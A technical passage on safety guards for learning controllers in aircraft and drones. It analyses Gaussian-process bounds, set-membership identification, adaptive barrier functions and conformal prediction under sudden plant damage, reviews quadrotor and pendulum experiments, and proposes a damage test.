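Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, state what it takes to make the intervals hold everywhere at once. The unknown part of the plant must have a norm of at most B, where the norm measures how large and how rough a function is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error then lies within β standard deviations of the estimate at every state and after every measurement, where

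β = B + 4σ·√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σ describes the sensor noise and γₙ measures how much n measurements can reveal about the function. Someone has to supply B in advance, like the bound E in the theorists' proofs. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical intervals too cautious for efficient learning, so they set β to 2 in their experiments. That gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, which is weaker than one for all states together.

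If the plant changes, the old data no longer describe the function the guard is trying to learn. Fisac and colleagues note that while settings such as ℓ stay fixed, the values of new measurements change only the mean. The interval's width depends on where the guard measured, so the interval keeps narrowing even when the new values are far from the predictions.

Suppose the guard took 20 measurements at a deviation of 2 while the aircraft was intact. They averaged zero, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. After the damage, measurements at the same deviation average 0.2. The guard needs about 1,650 new measurements before its 95% interval contains the true error. At ten measurements a second, that takes nearly three minutes.

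For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest treating time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements gradually lose influence. After sudden damage, the guard would first have to detect the damage and then discard the old measurements all at once.

### Ruling out coefficients one measurement at a time

Set-membership identification avoids probabilities by assuming a hard limit on the noise and gusts. Let w be their combined effect in

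x(next) = ax + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

For a positive deviation x, each step shows that a lies between

(x(next) − u − 0.1)/x and (x(next) − u + 0.1)/x

If x = 1, u = −1 and the next deviation is 0.34, then a lies between 1.24 and 1.44. The guard keeps only the values of a consistent with every measurement so far. The true value is always among them as long as a stays constant and the limit on w is right.

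Each measurement narrows a to within 0.1/x, so large deviations are the most informative, but a guard is designed to prevent them.

The method can fail without warning if a changes. Suppose earlier data have narrowed a to between 1.18 and 1.22, and damage then raises it to 1.3. At deviations up to 2.5, a gust of −0.1 can hide the change, because 1.3x − 0.1 is no larger than 1.22x + 0.1. At a deviation of 2.6, the guard detects the change even with that gust. If the learner commands 0.5, the next deviation is 3.78, while the old range allows at most 3.77.

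The guard has now detected that its range is wrong, but the deviation can no longer be corrected. Even with full correction and the most helpful gust, the next deviation is 1.3 × 3.78 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.81, and it keeps growing. The guard allowed the learner's command because every deviation up to 4.09 was recoverable under the old range.

Designers can widen the range at every step by the most that the value of a could have changed since the previous step. This amount is tiny for wear, but for sudden damage it is the whole jump of 0.1, so the range always includes 1.3 and the guard must again use the fixed wide bound. The exploration proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues also intersects each new confidence interval with the old ones, so that commands once shown to be safe stay safe. The proof therefore holds only if the plant doesn't change.

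### Barrier functions that adapt

An adaptive control barrier function combines a safety filter with a learning rule, and its proof mirrors the theorists' Lyapunov argument. A continuous-time version of the aircraft is

dx/dt = θx + u

where θ = 0.2 gives a recoverable limit of 1/0.2 = 5, and θ = 0.3 gives 3.33, as before. Let h = L − x be the distance from a limit L on the positive side, and θ̂ the current estimate of θ. The filter accepts only commands with θ̂x + u ≤ 0, and the estimate follows dθ̂/dt = γx. Now define

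H = h − (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

Differentiating gives

dH/dt = −θx − u + (θ − θ̂)x = −(θ̂x + u) ≥ 0

The unknown θ cancels, and H never falls. If H starts at zero or above, h also stays at zero or above, and the aircraft never crosses the limit. The guard doesn't have to learn θ correctly for this to work.

The filter in this form is very strict, because it never allows a command that its estimate says would bring the aircraft closer to the limit. The robust adaptive version requires only

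θ̂x + u ≤ α·(h − D²/(2γ))

for some α > 0, where D is the largest possible error in the estimate. The aircraft may now approach the limit, but only as far as a margin of D²/(2γ) according to the estimate. With D = 0.1, the margin is 0.5 for γ = 0.01 and 0.05 for γ = 0.1. Set-membership identification can reduce D as data come in, and the margin shrinks with it.

If the machine's parameters θ jump, the estimation error grows and H drops at once. The margin is enough to absorb the drop only if the error bound D was large enough to include the jump, so a designer who has let the data reduce D has also removed the protection against damage. A larger learning gain γ reduces the margin in theory, but fast learning amplifies noise and can become unstable when the actuators lag.

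The proof also places no limit on the command u. At a deviation of 4 with θ = 0.3, holding the aircraft still takes a command of −1.2, which the elevator can't deliver. In addition, the proof assumes that the unknown effect is a parameter multiplied by a known function. The effect of a missing piece of tail may fit that description, but the effect of a piece flapping loose probably doesn't.

### Conformal prediction and long-run averages

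Conformal prediction bounds the model's next error without assuming smoothness or a particular kind of noise. The guard stores the sizes of its model's past errors, say 99 of them, and uses the 95th smallest as its bound. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the bound. Zheng and colleagues describe a use of such bounds in perception, where the bounds indicate how far the rest of the system can rely on a neural network's reading of its sensors.

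A recoverable-set proof needs the bound to hold at every step, and 95% is far too low for that. At ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps. If we add up the chance of a miss at each step, keeping the total below 1% for the hour requires a bound that fails less than once in 3.6 million steps. The guard then has to store at least 3.6 million past errors, or 100 hours of flight, all from an aircraft in the same condition as this one.

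Damage breaks the assumption about the ranking, because errors after the damage are larger than those before it. Adaptive versions of the method correct for this by changing the bound after every step. A simple one is

q(t+1) = q(t) + η·(m(t) − 0.05)

where q is the bound, and m is 1 if the last error exceeded it and 0 if it didn't. With η = 0.1, a miss raises the bound by 0.095 and a success lowers it by 0.005. Adding up these changes over T steps gives

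(number of misses) − 0.05T = (q(T+1) − q(1))/η

If the bound varies by no more than 1, the miss rate over 10,000 steps must be between 4.9% and 5.1%. This is true however the plant changes, as long as the errors stay bounded.

However, this result is about averages. Suppose the bound is 0.1 when damage raises the error to 0.3. The bound rises to 0.195, 0.29 and then 0.385, so it is too low for three steps in a row. Three misses hardly affect an average over 10,000 steps, but they come just after the damage, when a correct bound matters most.

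### Experiments on drones and a simulated pendulum

Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, used a guard to constrain a learner on a real quadrotor. The drone had to keep a ground vehicle in view at all times while learning a model of the vehicle's motion. The guard used reachability analysis with worst-case limits on that unknown motion, so the uncertainty was in the target rather than the drone.

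Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, went further by learning the worst-case disturbance during flight and periodically recomputing the safe set. Their quadrotor stayed safe and learned an altitude controller that performed better than their hand-tuned one. The learned disturbance depended on the quadrotor's state, so the method is better suited to effects such as air pushing back near the ground than to a part breaking.

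Fisac and colleagues extended this work to drones that had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The guard's model had two state variables, height and vertical speed, and treated every other effect as an unknown but bounded acceleration. For each state, they calculated the smallest clearance that the best possible controller could guarantee against the worst such disturbance. The safe set contains the states where that clearance is at least zero.

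In the first test, the learner started with all its weights at zero, so the drone went into free fall. With a fixed bound of 1.5 metres per second squared on the unknown acceleration, the guard applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. The guard's repeated interventions slowed the learning, but the drone never crashed, and after about 60 seconds it was roughly following its commanded path, down to a height of 0.1 metres.

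The second test is useful evidence because the guard recovered from a mistake in its own learning. It learned a bound on the disturbances from ten seconds of data, then took about two seconds to compute a new safe set, which turned out to be too permissive. The drone then measured disturbances close to the new bound, and the guard repeatedly kept it away from the floor. A set based on 20 seconds of data was more accurate, and the drone went back to following its path.

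The third test comes closest to sudden damage. A lighter drone was following a slow wave with a bound of 2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan near the floor. With a program checking the bound against new measurements, the drone detected the airflow and stayed above it. Without that program, the drone hit the ground several times, even though its guard was working as designed.

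Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated upright pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction. The controller was a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons, and the method used Gaussian-process intervals to find the states from which the controller could still bring the pendulum back. After 50 measurements, this region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell. Its dynamics stayed the same throughout, so the experiment only tested learning on a machine that does not change.

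Other researchers have worked on reducing the computation needed to update a guard. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) learns a Gaussian-process model during flight and saves computation by checking fewer points in regions where the model is more certain. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) learns a safe controller in simulation and uses it to update a cautious safe set as the robot gathers data. It cites a reachability calculation that took three days for a plant with four state variables. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) reports a simulation of a quadcopter with ten state variables, in which the safe set shrinks when wind starts during the run.

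| Test | Machine | What changed during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gillula, tracking | Real quadrotor | The motion of the ground vehicle |
| Fisac and colleagues, free fall | Real quadrotor | The learned controller |
| Fisac and colleagues, learned bound | Real quadrotor | The controller and the guard's bound |
| Fisac and colleagues, fan | Real quadrotor | The surrounding air |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Simulated pendulum | The controller and the model |
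| *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* | Simulated quadcopter | The wind |

The machine itself stayed the same in all of these tests. A fan pushes on a drone from outside, but the motors keep their full strength and the drone can fly out of the airflow. It can't fly away from a broken propeller. The 2026 flights described earlier did change the machine, because the quadrotor carried 35% extra payload, but they measured how well it tracked its path, not whether a guard kept it safe.

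### Acting before the error matters

Fisac and colleagues prove that a guard can be safe even if its model is wrong in most places. The model's error bound only has to be right along one contour of the safety calculation, between the plant's current state and the edge of the safe set. If the fallback controller takes over inside that contour, the plant can't cross it.

For the damaged aircraft, each contour is a size of deviation. The fallback controller designed for a coefficient of 1.2 still reduces every deviation below 3.33 when the coefficient is 1.3. If it takes over at 3, the aircraft recovers even with the uncorrected model, but at 4 the aircraft is lost. The guard therefore has to respond to signs that its model may be wrong while the deviation is still small, because correcting the model later won't save the aircraft.

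Detecting that an old bound is wrong takes far fewer measurements than learning a new one. For the guard with 20 measurements from the intact aircraft, the probability that the true error lies within its old bound starts at 0.95. It falls to 0.87 after one new measurement of 0.2, to 0.64 after a second, and to 0.34 after a third. Fisac and colleagues hand control to the fallback controller when this probability drops below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would react to the third measurement, whereas its interval would need about 1,650 measurements to become correct again.

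Even three steps can be too many. If the damage comes at a deviation of zero and the learner commands +1 each time, the deviation goes to 1, then 2.3, then 3.99, and the last is too large to recover from. The old guard would accept all three commands. A faster alarm would need a higher threshold, but Fisac and colleagues warn that a threshold close to the starting probability makes the guard intervene over minor discrepancies.

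The check is also local, giving the probability that the bound holds at the drone's present state but not at the states it would pass through on the way to safety. Checking a whole contour would give a stronger guarantee, but in 2017 the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time.

In the fan test, the airflow grew stronger towards the floor, which favoured this approach because the descending drone met weaker airflow first and had time to turn back. If a propeller breaks ten centimetres above the floor, there is no such warning, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the height and speed that the guard had allowed beforehand.

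A reasonable design would therefore use the wide bound to limit how close the learner may go to the edge, and the learned bound mainly as an alarm. This would give the learner less freedom than supporters of learned bounds hope for. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend that learned components in general report an "unknown" or degraded status when their assumptions fail or their uncertainty grows too large.

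### A test with real damage

A decisive experiment would damage the machine in flight while the guard was running. A small fixed-wing drone could drop a section of its tail on command, and a quadrotor could shed part of a propeller blade. A computer would choose the moment at random, so that some of the damage happened when the drone was near the edge of its safe set. The learner would have to fly aggressively, because a cautious one would give the guard nothing to correct.

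Before the flights, the guard's designers would state the range of damage they claim it covers. Separate teams would fly the same drone with a wide fixed bound, with a learned bound, and with a learned bound that falls back on the wide one after an alarm. Flying the same missions with a frozen controller would show how much performance the learner adds under each guard. If a design got through 300 damaged flights without a violation, the engineers could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of such flights.

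They would also need to know where each drone was when it was damaged, because some would already be outside the damaged machine's recoverable set, where no controller could have saved them. If many drones were lost in this way under the learned bound and none under the wide bound, the wide bound's margin would be justified, and supporters of guards would have to accept the lower performance that comes with it.

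Losses under the wide bound, within the range its designers had claimed, would weaken the case for guards much more. They would mean that real damage had changed something the model left out, and a proof based on the same model would fail for the same reason.
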